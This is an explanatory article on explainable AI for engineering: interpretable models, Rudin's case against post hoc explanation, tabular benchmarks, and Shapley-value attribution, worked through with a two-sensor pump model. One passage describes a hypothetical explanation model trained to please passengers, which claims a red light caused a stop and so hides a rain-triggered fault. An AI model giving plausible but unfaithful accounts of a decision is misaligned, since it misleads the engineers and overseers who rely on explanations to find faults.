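# Explainable AI in engineering: concepts, tools, applications and what explanations guarantee

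## What an explanation of a machine-learning model is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods that let people understand why a machine-learning model gave the output it did. Engineers use such models to forecast when a bearing will fail, find defects in images of manufactured parts and monitor power grids, but most of these models produce an output without the reasons for it. In a technical specification, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as the property of a system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. The audience matters because an explanation that satisfies the programmer who built a model may not help the operator of a pump understand it.

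### Models, features and predictions

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns inputs, called features, into an output, called a prediction. A feature might be a temperature or a vibration level. A prediction can concern the future (this pump will fail) or the present (this weld has a crack). An engineer who calculates the pressure drop in a pipe also uses a function, but takes it from physics. The builder of a machine-learning model chooses only a general form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these parameters until the model's outputs fit recorded cases.

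The choice of features limits what any explanation can contain. ISO/IEC note that the algorithm does not go back to the object itself, so if nobody measured the pump's oil, no explanation of the model can mention oil. Software often condenses a vibration signal into a few numerical features before the model receives it, so an explanation in terms of those features is one step removed from what the sensor recorded.

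For example, suppose a model receives two sensor readings from a pump, vibration *v* and temperature *t*, each either normal (0) or high (1). It returns the risk *f(v, t)* that the pump will fail, and an alarm sounds when the risk reaches 50%. The numbers in this example are made up and few enough to check by hand.

| Vibration *v* | Temperature *t* | Failure risk *f(v, t)* | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
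| normal (0) | normal (0) | 10% | no |
| high (1) | normal (0) | 30% | no |
| normal (0) | high (1) | 20% | no |
| high (1) | high (1) | 80% | yes |

### Black boxes and readable models

Anyone can read this model because it consists entirely of the table. With twenty sensors of the same kind, the table would have 2²⁰ rows, a little over a million, and real sensors deliver a continuous range of values, which no table can list in full. Deep neural networks replace the table with many layers of arithmetic. Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, put the number of parameters in networks for complex tasks at millions or even billions. A person can look up every parameter and still not know why the network gave 80% rather than 20%.

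People call such a model a black box, a term for which ISO/IEC distinguish two meanings. A *closed* box gives the user only its outputs. An *opaque* box has a structure that does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. If a vendor sold the pump model inside a sealed unit, it would be closed but not opaque, because an engineer could enter the four combinations and write down the whole table. A large network remains opaque even when its parameters are published. Opacity is the harder problem because changing the licence or giving more access does not remove it. Below, "black box" means an opaque one.

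An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches its output. A strict test is simulatability, the ability of a person to work through the model mentally and arrive at the same output. Short decision trees, which lead from one yes-or-no question to the next, pass this test. Interpretability is still a matter of degree, and it depends on what the reader wants to know. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, point out that someone can see a whole decision tree and still be unable to tell which variables raise the result and which lower it.

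When nobody can read a model, an analyst can compute a post hoc explanation after training, for instance by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. Analysts can also apply the same techniques to readable models. Some researchers argue that engineers should use readable models wherever they can, to avoid needing post hoc explanations.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the 80% risk at (1,1). A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs. In the pump model, each high reading raises the risk, and raises it more when the other reading is also high. A local finding can mislead when applied to other inputs. Returning the temperature to normal would lower the risk by 50 points at (1,1), but by only 10 at (0,1), where vibration is normal.

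The words "explainable" and "interpretable" are not used consistently. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explainability concerns the mechanism, or "how" the system made a decision, while interpretability concerns "why" it did and what the output means to its user. Ali and colleagues nearly reverse these definitions, using interpretability for what lets developers look into the model's working and explainability for what gives end users insight into a decision. ISO/IEC notes the "terminological inconsistency" and uses "explainability" for all of these concepts. Readers therefore have to check what each paper means by either word.

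### Three answers to one alarm

Suppose both readings go high and the alarm sounds. Asked why, a competent person might answer "vibration", "both readings together" or "a worn bearing".

If the question is which reading counted for more, the answer is vibration. Returning only vibration to normal would lower the risk by 60 points, from 80% to 20%, while returning only temperature to normal would lower it by 50. Starting instead from a healthy pump, high vibration alone would add 20 points and high temperature alone would add 10. Vibration has the larger effect in both comparisons in this example, but the size of each reading's effect depends on the starting point. Any method that assigns each feature a single number therefore needs a rule for handling this difference, and the Shapley value, from game theory, is one such rule.

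"Vibration" is an incomplete explanation of the alarm, though, because high vibration with normal temperature gives a 30% risk and no alarm. "Both together" better explains why the risk crossed the threshold. If the two effects added up, the risk at (1,1) would be 10 + 20 + 10 = 40%, and there would have been no alarm. The other 40 percentage points appear only when both readings are high, so they can't be attributed to either sensor alone.

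An explanation of the alarm depends on the threshold as much as on the model. If the plant lowered the threshold to 25%, high vibration alone would set off the alarm, but high temperature alone would not. High vibration would then be enough to explain the alarm, even though the model had not changed. Explaining the model's 80% output is therefore a different task from explaining the alarm, and people who ask for "the explanation" often have not decided which they want.

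"A worn bearing" is a different kind of answer, because the model has no input for bearings. A worn bearing may produce vibration and heat, but so may a misaligned shaft, and the model returns 80% in either case. The claim may be true, and it is probably the one the maintenance crew cares about most, but the evidence for it has to come from outside *f*, either from knowledge of pumps or from opening the casing and inspecting the bearing.

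### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it is true of the model it explains, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person, whether or not it is true. Gomes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical self-driving car that has a fault and stops whenever it rains. A second model, trained to produce explanations that passengers like, explains the car's behaviour. Passengers expect cars to stop at red lights, so the second model produces the explanation that the light was red. This explanation is plausible but false, and it hides the fault that an engineer would want to find.

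Gomes and colleagues expect an explanation to stay truthful if builders train the driving model to produce it along with the driving commands. That seems too hopeful, because they say the training would aim at "satisfactory explanations". It would then push the combined model towards explanations that please people, just as training did with the separate model.

One can partly check an explanation by treating it as a rule and comparing the rule's outputs with the system's. ISO/IEC call this agreement behavioural accuracy. "The alarm sounds when vibration is high" agrees with the pump model in three rows of the table and fails at (1,0), while "The alarm sounds when both are high" agrees in all four. Agreement on outputs is weaker than faithfulness to how the model calculates them, since two quite different calculations can produce the same four results.

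ISO/IEC similarly distinguish a rationale, which identifies what actually affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whatever the system relied on. If the pump model had a third input, the pump's age, and that alone had produced the 80%, an engineer could still justify a shutdown from the two high readings and might be right to order it. But the justification would be wrong as an account of the model. ISO/IEC nevertheless count both as explanations, and they allow an explanation for end users to favour comprehension over faithfulness to the inner workings. That is defensible if the user only needs to know what to change, but such an explanation is a poor basis for finding out whether the model is sound.

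### Four questions an engineer may be asking

Behind a request for an explanation there may be any of four questions, and evidence that settles one can be useless for the next.

Developers ask *"What did the model use?"*, usually when they are looking for a fault in the model or its data. The answer can be checked against the model itself, and it must above all be faithful, because an explanation that makes the model look more sensible than it is can hide the fault. Such explanations may refer to internal details that would mean nothing to an operator.

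The maintenance engineer asks *what is wrong with the machine?* Here even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead, because the model may rely on a pattern unrelated to the cause of the trouble. Ali and colleagues warn that the correlations an algorithm extracts are not guaranteed to relate to real causal connections. Lists of audiences for explanations tend to leave out the engineer's question. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation for the US defence research agency DARPA, names developers, end users and regulators, all of whom want to know something about the system. Gomes and colleagues describe domain specialists who want to know whether the model reasons as they would. ISO/IEC do include users who want to learn about the subject matter itself, such as a biologist looking for the causes of an illness, and the maintenance engineer is in the same position.

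Whether the operator should act on an alarm depends largely on costs. Suppose a shutdown costs *S*, a failure costs *L*, and a shutdown prevents the failure. If the predicted chance of failure is 80%, continuing to run the pump costs 0.8*L* on average, so stopping it is worthwhile when *S* is less than 0.8*L*. This calculation holds only if the 80% is reliable, meaning that about eight in ten pumps with such readings do fail. An explanation that ranks vibration above temperature provides none of these figures, but it can still help if it reveals a reason to doubt the prediction, such as reliance on a vibration sensor that the operator knows is loose.

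The certifier, or other approver, must decide whether the system may go into service. That decision covers every condition the pump will meet, including those in which no alarm sounds. If the model's 30% at (1,0) is right, three in ten pumps with high vibration and normal temperature will fail without warning, and no explanation of the alarm at (1,1) would reveal that. Ali and colleagues say that Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions of an image that influenced a network, does not guarantee that the network is fit for medical diagnosis. They regard XAI tools as an essential but insufficient step towards deciding whether to trust a system. It is hard to dispute that the tools are insufficient, but whether they are essential is more debatable. In some settings, though, the law requires an explanation whatever its value as evidence.

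### From expert systems to engineering

The wish for explanations is much older than neural networks. In the 1970s programmers built expert systems from hand-written rules, and such a system could list the rules behind a conclusion. MYCIN, a research prototype that diagnosed blood infections, worked this way. SOPHIE, which taught students to find faults in electronic circuits, could explain its troubleshooting in qualitative terms, although it ultimately relied on a numerical circuit simulator. This looks like an early case of an explanation whose reasoning differed from the underlying calculation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) judges that summaries of these early systems' inner workings did not give users enough to understand them, and that the systems were too brittle for real conditions. The criticism of the summaries still applies to much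 later work.

When learned models replaced hand-written rules, systems no longer had a list of rules to print as an explanation. DARPA drew up its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Eleven teams took three approaches: altering neural networks to learn more explainable features, building models with a readable structure, and experimenting on a black box to infer a simpler approximation of it. Another team studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA held that an explanation's effectiveness can be judged only by how it helps a person, and its evaluation plan compared users who received full explanations, partial ones or none. According to Turek, the user studies had 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was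 hard enough for help to matter.

*Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, a 2024 survey, found that the most discussed uses of explainable AI were predictive maintenance and the diagnosis and prognosis of faults. Product development, process control and inventory management were rarely discussed. Most of the explanations were rankings of feature importance, and most came from post hoc methods such as SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the features, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box near one input. These rankings address the developer's question, but the survey found that the methods had trouble giving people on the factory floor real-time insight or recommendations they could act on at once.

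## Models simple enough to read

An engineer who trains a readable model does not need the feature rankings common in industry. The main dispute about such models is how much accuracy they lose, which depends on the data.

### Coefficients, questions and curves

The pump table from the previous section fits in one line:

*f* = 10 + 20*v* + 10*t* + 40*vt*

Here *f* is in percent. The last term adds 40 points only when both readings are high, because *vt* is otherwise zero.

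A linear model has no such last term. It is a constant plus a coefficient times each feature, and each coefficient is the change in the output per unit of that feature, whatever the other features are. That makes it easy to read, but it doesn't fit this pump. Suppose a plant has records of 1,000 pumps that failed at exactly the rates in the table: 900 with normal readings, 50 with only high vibration, 45 with only high temperature and 5 with both. The linear model with the smallest squared error then predicts risks of about 10%, 33%, 24% and 47% for the four groups. The last figure should be 80%, and because all four are below the 50% threshold, the alarm never sounds. Yet the model's average squared error, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0, is 0.1002, barely above the 0.0995 from predicting the table's rates, because the large mistake affects only five of the 1,000 pumps.

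A decision tree handles the pump without a special term. Its top question is whether vibration is high, each branch then has a question about temperature, and the four end points hold the four risks. A person reads a prediction by following one path. The difficulty is size. Older algorithms such as CART, from 1984, choose one question at a time and do not search for the best whole tree. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. She proposes minimising

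(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of conditions)

over all trees or rule lists. With *λ* = 0.01, a further condition is worth including only if it lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard, but an algorithm called CORELS finished it in under a minute on criminal records from Florida. It returned three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences. They predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors.

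A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve:

*y* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The risk might stay flat up to 70 °C and then climb steeply, which a single coefficient cannot represent. A person reads a prediction by looking up the height of each curve and adding the heights to *b*.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM fitted in many small steps. The algorithm starts from a constant, fits a tiny tree to the remaining errors using only one feature, and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the temperature trees add up to a single stepped curve. The algorithm can then add terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for pairs of features, each of which can be read as a coloured grid. The pump model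 needs such a term because each sensor has only two values, so a curve can do no more than a coefficient, and a GAM without pairs would miss the same alarms as the linear model. But twenty sensors form 190 pairs, and a model that used them all would hardly be readable.

### Formulas, physics and written rules

Symbolic regression searches for a formula. The program PySR builds candidates from features, constants and operations, alters and recombines the better ones, and weighs accuracy against length. It could recover the one-line formula above from the pump table. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable models on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. Pairwise tests found no significant difference in accuracy between PySR's formulas and EBMs. However, PySR did relatively worse on larger datasets, where its formulas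 stayed small. Billa and colleagues suspect that the selection rule penalises length too heavily.

Engineers often know part of the formula already. Hamilton and Ali (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, describe hybrids in which a physical model gives the general course of wear and a learned model corrects it from sensor readings. For a ball bearing, the physical part could be the standard life formula (*C*/*P*)³, where *C* is the bearing's load rating and *P* is the actual load. The formula gives the number of revolutions, in millions, that 90% of such bearings should survive. Doubling the load cuts this life to an eighth. A learned factor *g* could adjust the result for vibration and temperature. If *g* is a neural network, that part remains a black box. This matters little if *g* can only vary between 0.9 and 1.1, but if it can vary between 0.01 and 10, an engineer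 can learn very little about the prediction from the cube law.

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with written rules. For vibration analysis, Hamilton and Ali mention that experts could write an ontology (a structured vocabulary of parts and their relations) with rules for inferring likely failures. A network might turn the raw signal into the statement "strong peak at the outer-ring frequency", and a rule would then infer that the bearing's outer ring is damaged. Hamilton and Ali expect such systems to show which rules, facts and sensor patterns led to a decision. They also expect engineers to use the rules as automatic tests, since a violated rule points to a bug or to a conflict between the data and expert knowledge. These are expectations for a proposed architecture, not measured results. In the bearing example, an engineer could check everything after the statement about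 the peak, but not how the network arrived at it. Experts must also keep the rules up to date. Hamilton and Ali list this upkeep and many false alarms among the weaknesses of rule-based systems.

Machine-learning toolkits now offer more useful interfaces for readable models than in 2018, when Rudin complained that there were few. InterpretML, an open-source Python package that provides the EBM, handles both readable models and black boxes through one interface, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes. Billa and colleagues, who gave priority to methods with stable public software, used InterpretML, version 1.5.9 of PySR, and GOSDT, which searches for the best small tree. They took linear models and ordinary trees from the general library scikit-learn. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than the ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate. But GOSDT accepts only yes-or-no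 features, so someone must first split each sensor's range at chosen thresholds. Methods that search for small models also took significantly longer to train.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should replace black-box models in high-stakes uses with interpretable ones instead of trying to explain them.

**A post hoc explanation must be wrong for some inputs.** If it matched the black box on every input, Rudin reasons, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. A reader can't tell which inputs it gets wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Even if their outputs always agreed, that would not show that the two use the same features.

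This argument works against explanations that are stand-in models, but not against every statement about a black box. "Returning vibration to normal would lower this pump's risk from 80% to 20%" can be exactly true of a neural network without reproducing the network. Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason, that they leave out too much. For instance, a map of which parts of an image a network relies on does not show how the network uses them. That objection is fair, but an incomplete explanation can still be true.

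**For many problems with structured data, a readable model is as accurate.** Structured data here means tables whose columns have a meaning, such as temperature or age. Rudin's support for this premise is partly experience and partly a mathematical argument about the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect. In symbols, for a class of models *F* with training error *L* and best model *f*\*, the set is

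{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* }

where *θ* is the extra error one is willing to accept. Its members can differ greatly, and a ranking of features taken from one may not hold for another.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, give conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within distance *δ*. If the set contains a whole ball of radius *δ*, it must contain a simple model, because one lies within *δ* of the ball's centre. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends this result to the number of simple models, so a set with room for four separate balls contains at least four. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that noise makes the set large. When the same readings sometimes precede a failure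 and sometimes do not, complicated models generalise badly, and many simpler ones do about as well.

The theorem guarantees a simple model with nearly the same average error, but that may not be enough for an engineer. With *θ* = 0.001, the Rashomon set contains both the correct formula and the linear pump model, which misses every alarm. For high-stakes uses, "as accurate" would also have to mean accurate on the rare dangerous cases.

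Rudin concludes from these two premises that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. She suggests prohibiting the deployment of a black box where an equally accurate readable model exists, or, as a weaker rule, requiring a report of how accurate readable models are on the same task. She also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When her team predicted failures in New York's power grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining improved accuracy more, and the most accurate final models were sparse.

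### How much accuracy a readable model costs

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing comparison of methods on 51 real tables, selected by hand from 1,053 datasets. It rates each method by Elo, the system used for chess players. A default random forest, a large collection of decision trees, has 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means a method should win on ten datasets for each one it loses. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the standings from the end of October 2026. XGBoost, in the table below, adds up the predictions of many decision trees. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables, and can predict for a new table without retraining.

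| Method | All 51 datasets | 13 regression | 38 classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (tuned) | 949 | 397 | 1,027 |
| EBM (tuned) | 1,220 | 1,105 | 1,268 |
| XGBoost (tuned) | 1,336 | 1,422 | 1,340 |
| Kumo-Tabular (default) | 1,957 | 2,395 | 1,920 |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 60% of classification datasets and 86% of regression datasets, though 13 datasets leave wide error margins. Elo ratings don't reflect the size of each win. The leaderboard also lists how much lower the best method's error is than each method's, averaged over the datasets. It is 21% lower than the EBM's, 18% lower than XGBoost's and 35% lower than the linear model's. By this measure, the EBM is fairly close to XGBoost, and both are well behind the leaders.

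Those leaders are foundation models, which are a problem for Rudin's second premise. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), a study of one such model's internals, calls their processing opaque. In 2025 Rudin still wrote that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems and could not. That no longer looks right as a general claim about tabular data. The gain may still be modest in absolute terms. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a library for these models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees such as XGBoost.

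On some data, more complex models have little or no advantage over readable ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a score of 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine (EBM) on a noisy health survey, against 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that the EBM did better than two boosted-tree methods on average over 40 datasets. But 16 of those datasets were synthetic, and without them the three methods perform about equally well.

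These results fit Rudin's view that noise determines whether simple models do as well as complex ones, but the view is hard to apply in advance because engineers rarely know how noisy a problem is until they have tried several models. The choice of readable model also matters. In 2018 Rudin included logistic regression, the linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, among the simple methods that often do as well as complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression with XGBoost on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset they are nearly equal, with logistic regression scoring 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scores 0.358, a single decision tree 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974.

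The leaderboard is an uncertain guide for machine data because Erickson and colleagues left out data whose successive records depend on one another, as sensor readings from one pump usually do. They also left out images and similar data for which a table may not be a reasonable format.

Rudin concedes that neural networks dominate on images. She attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin, Chen and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy, for example by having them compare a new image with stored cases. A person can inspect the cases, but the network's calculation of similarity is as opaque as before.

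Raw vibration signals raise a similar difficulty, because nobody can interpret a coefficient for the 14,382nd sample of a waveform. A readable model needs condensed features instead, such as the signal's overall strength or how sharply it peaks. Hamilton and Ali report that deep learning is generally more accurate in predictive maintenance than traditional rule-based systems. Their finding doesn't show whether deep learning is also more accurate than an EBM trained on well-chosen vibration features, which would be a fairer comparison because hand-written rules are a weak baseline.

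### Replies to Rudin

Some critics agree that readable models are good but deny that they are always available. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can retrofit a readable model to an existing system. A plant that bought a sealed monitoring unit ten years ago can either explain it post hoc or replace it, and replacement may not be feasible. The paper also cites a study of two public policy areas in which readable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes.

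*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an explanation of one prediction can be useful without being complete, because it can suggest hypotheses to test. This seems right for debugging. If an explanation points to a loose sensor, a technician can check it, and it hardly matters whether the explanation was right about the rest of the model. The argument is weaker when people must act on an explanation before anyone can test it.

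*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the further criticism that a post hoc explanation would not justify accepting a model's output even if it reproduced the model's reasoning. This criticism applies equally to readable models, because their reasoning can be bad even though it is fully visible.

An engineer can often avoid choosing sides. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving through GAMs to more complex models, and measuring how much each step improves predictive performance. These measurements are roughly what Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies to report.

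### A readable coefficient with the wrong sign

Suppose another plant has pumps that follow the same table but no vibration sensors. Of its pumps with normal temperature, nine in ten happen to have high vibration, while of its hot pumps only one in ten does. The average risk at normal temperature is then 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28%, and at high temperature it is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26%. A linear model trained on these records would be

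risk = 28 − 2*t*

The model is easy to read, and its predictions are right on average for this plant. Yet the table shows that heat raises the risk at both levels of vibration, by 10 points at one and 50 at the other. An operator who read the minus sign as a reason to run the pumps hot would cause failures.

A neural network trained on the same records would learn the same pattern, so readability neither caused this error nor prevents it. Rudin writes that past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them, and that a model that uses them can still be readable. But a readable model gives engineers a chance to notice the error. An engineer who knows pumps would distrust that minus sign at once and ask what the plant had failed to measure. In New York, Rudin's team showed its logistic regression models to the power engineers, whose comments helped to find faults in the dataset.

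## Dividing a prediction among its inputs: Shapley values and LIME

When a model is too large to read, engineers usually explain a prediction with attributions, numbers that measure each feature's share in it. High vibration adds more to the pump's risk when the temperature is also high, so an attribution method needs a rule for combining vibration's larger and smaller effects into one number.

### The Shapley value

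The most common rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's earnings among players who contribute unequally. In a prediction, the players are the features. A value function *W*(*S*) gives the model's output when only the features in the set *S*, called a coalition, are present. The simplest way to make a feature absent is to set it to its value in a reference input, called the baseline.

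We use the healthy pump (0,0) as the baseline for the alarm at (1,1). *W* is then 10 with no feature present, 30 with vibration alone, 20 with temperature alone and 80 with both. Next, we add the features one at a time and record how much each adds to *W*.

| Order of arrival | Vibration adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| vibration first | 20 | 50 |
| temperature first | 60 | 10 |
| average | 40 | 30 |

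The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 70, the difference between 80 and 10. For *M* features the formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *W*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *W*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition *S* without feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The second bracket is what *i* adds to *S*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

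Returning vibration to normal lowers this pump's risk by 60 points, so no repair would lower it by 40. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reports that published applied papers have mistaken an attribution for the change that would follow from changing the feature.

### What the uniqueness theorem establishes

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

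- Efficiency: the shares add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, so are its shares.

The pump example shows how the proof works. Its 70-point game is the sum of three simpler games. The first is worth 20 points when vibration is present, the second is worth 10 when temperature is present, and the third is worth 40 only when both are. Temperature adds nothing to the first game, so the dummy axiom gives it zero and efficiency gives vibration all 20 points. Likewise, temperature gets all 10 points from the second game. The two features are interchangeable in the third game, so symmetry gives each 20. By additivity, vibration's total must be 40 and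 temperature's must be 30. Any value function is a sum of games of this kind, so the axioms always determine a single answer.

The theorem applies only after someone has chosen *W*. Suppose this pump stands next to a heavy press and always vibrates, so the engineer uses (1,0) as the baseline. The attribution now divides a rise from 30% to 80%. Vibration already has its baseline value and gets 0, so temperature gets all 50 points. The model and the prediction have not changed, and both attributions satisfy all four axioms.

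The axioms are also open to question. Symmetry splits the 40-point interaction evenly, regardless of what an engineer knows about pumps. Game theorists also use other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight but whose shares do not generally add up to the total. To test the even split, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which having both a fever and a cough raised the risk of a disease by 60 points over the average. They asked how much of the increase was due to each symptom, and the even split was the most common answer. This is evidence that people find the split plausible, but it has no bearing on whether the split is faithful to a model.

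Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped several attribution methods under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Each method approximates the model near one input by a constant plus a number for each feature present. They showed that only Shapley values fit this form and have three properties: the constant and the numbers add up to the prediction, missing features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This result, too, holds only for a given way of treating absent features.

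SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues added for tree models, show the interaction separately. With the healthy baseline, they assign 20 points to vibration alone, 10 to temperature alone and 40 to the pair, matching the coefficients of the pump formula.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

One baseline pump rarely represents a whole plant, so most software uses a background set of recorded inputs. The attribution then explains the difference between the prediction and the average output over that set. There are two main ways to fill in an absent feature.

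The interventional method keeps the present features at their actual values and draws the absent ones from the background set, whether or not the combination makes sense. The conditional method draws the absent features only from cases with matching values for the present features.

Suppose a plant's records contain only pumps at (0,0) and (1,1), in equal numbers. The average risk is then 45%, which leaves 35 percentage points to divide between the two inputs at (1,1).

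With only vibration present, the interventional method sets the temperature to normal half the time and high half the time, so *W* = (30 + 80)/2 = 55. With only temperature present, *W* = (20 + 80)/2 = 50. The Shapley values are 20 for vibration and 15 for temperature. Under the conditional method, high vibration implies high temperature and vice versa, so *W* is 80 as soon as either is present, and each feature has a Shapley value of 17.5.

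The interventional calculation used the model's outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), input combinations that never occur in this plant. If retraining changed the output at (1,0) from 30% to 90% but no other output, the interventional values would become 35 and 0, although no recorded pump would get a different prediction. The conditional values would not change. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) raises the general objection that the calculation evaluates a model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

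Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional approach. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Heat and vibration may always occur together in a pump, but the model will still return an output if someone enters 1 for one and 0 for the other. One can therefore find each input's effect on the output by setting it by hand and leaving the others as they usually are, without knowing anything about pumps.

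Their main example is a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second, with data in which the two are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional method gives each feature half the credit. This is a serious error for a developer looking for faults, since the ignored feature could be a disconnected sensor. The dummy axiom does not prevent it, because the axiom concerns *W*, and under the conditional method *W* changes when the ignored feature becomes known.

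Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally. Because conditional values are hard to compute, they suggested assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional values. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this approximation is actually the right definition, and that trying to improve on it is a mistake.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the question. In one experiment they trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, so the experiment illustrates the interventional definition more than it tests it. In a linear model, a feature's interventional value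 is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average.

Conditional values did better in their second experiment. They took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 out of 1,000 genes and adding noise. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 true genes, because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. However, interventional values achieved a similar effect with a type of linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so one can change the model instead of the attribution method.

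Conditional values can also show that a model uses a feature indirectly. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts deaths, and the conditional method still gave it credit through related features such as waist circumference. The same approach could reveal that a model depends on a sensitive attribute that its builders removed.

A third approach, causal Shapley values, requires a diagram of the features' causes and effects. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) contrasts these values with interventional ones. Suppose vibration always heats the pump in this plant, but heat does not cause vibration. Setting vibration to high then also makes the temperature high, but setting the temperature does not change the vibration.

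| Treatment of absent features | Vibration | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 20 | 15 |
| conditional | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| causal, if vibration heats the pump | 32.5 | 2.5 |

Interventional values are the best of the three for a developer who wants to know what the model used, provided that someone checks how unrealistic the artificial inputs are. Conditional values help find measurements that carry information about a fault, but they don't identify its cause. Causal values come closest to what a maintenance engineer wants, but they depend on a correct causal diagram. Even with a correct diagram, a model may give weight to a suppressor variable, a feature that has no link to the fault but cancels noise in another feature.

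### Computing the values: KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

With 20 features there are 2²⁰ coalitions, about a million, and with 100 features nobody can go through them all. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works for any model and replaces the full sum with a regression:

1. Choose the input to explain and a background set.
2. Pick a number of coalitions.
3. For each coalition, keep the present features, fill in the rest from every background row, and average the model's outputs. This gives *W*(*S*).
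4. Give each coalition the weight (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*M* − |*S*|)], where C(*M*, |*S*|) is the number of coalitions of that size.
5. Fit a constant plus one number per present feature by weighted least squares, forcing the fit to be exact for the empty coalition and the full one.

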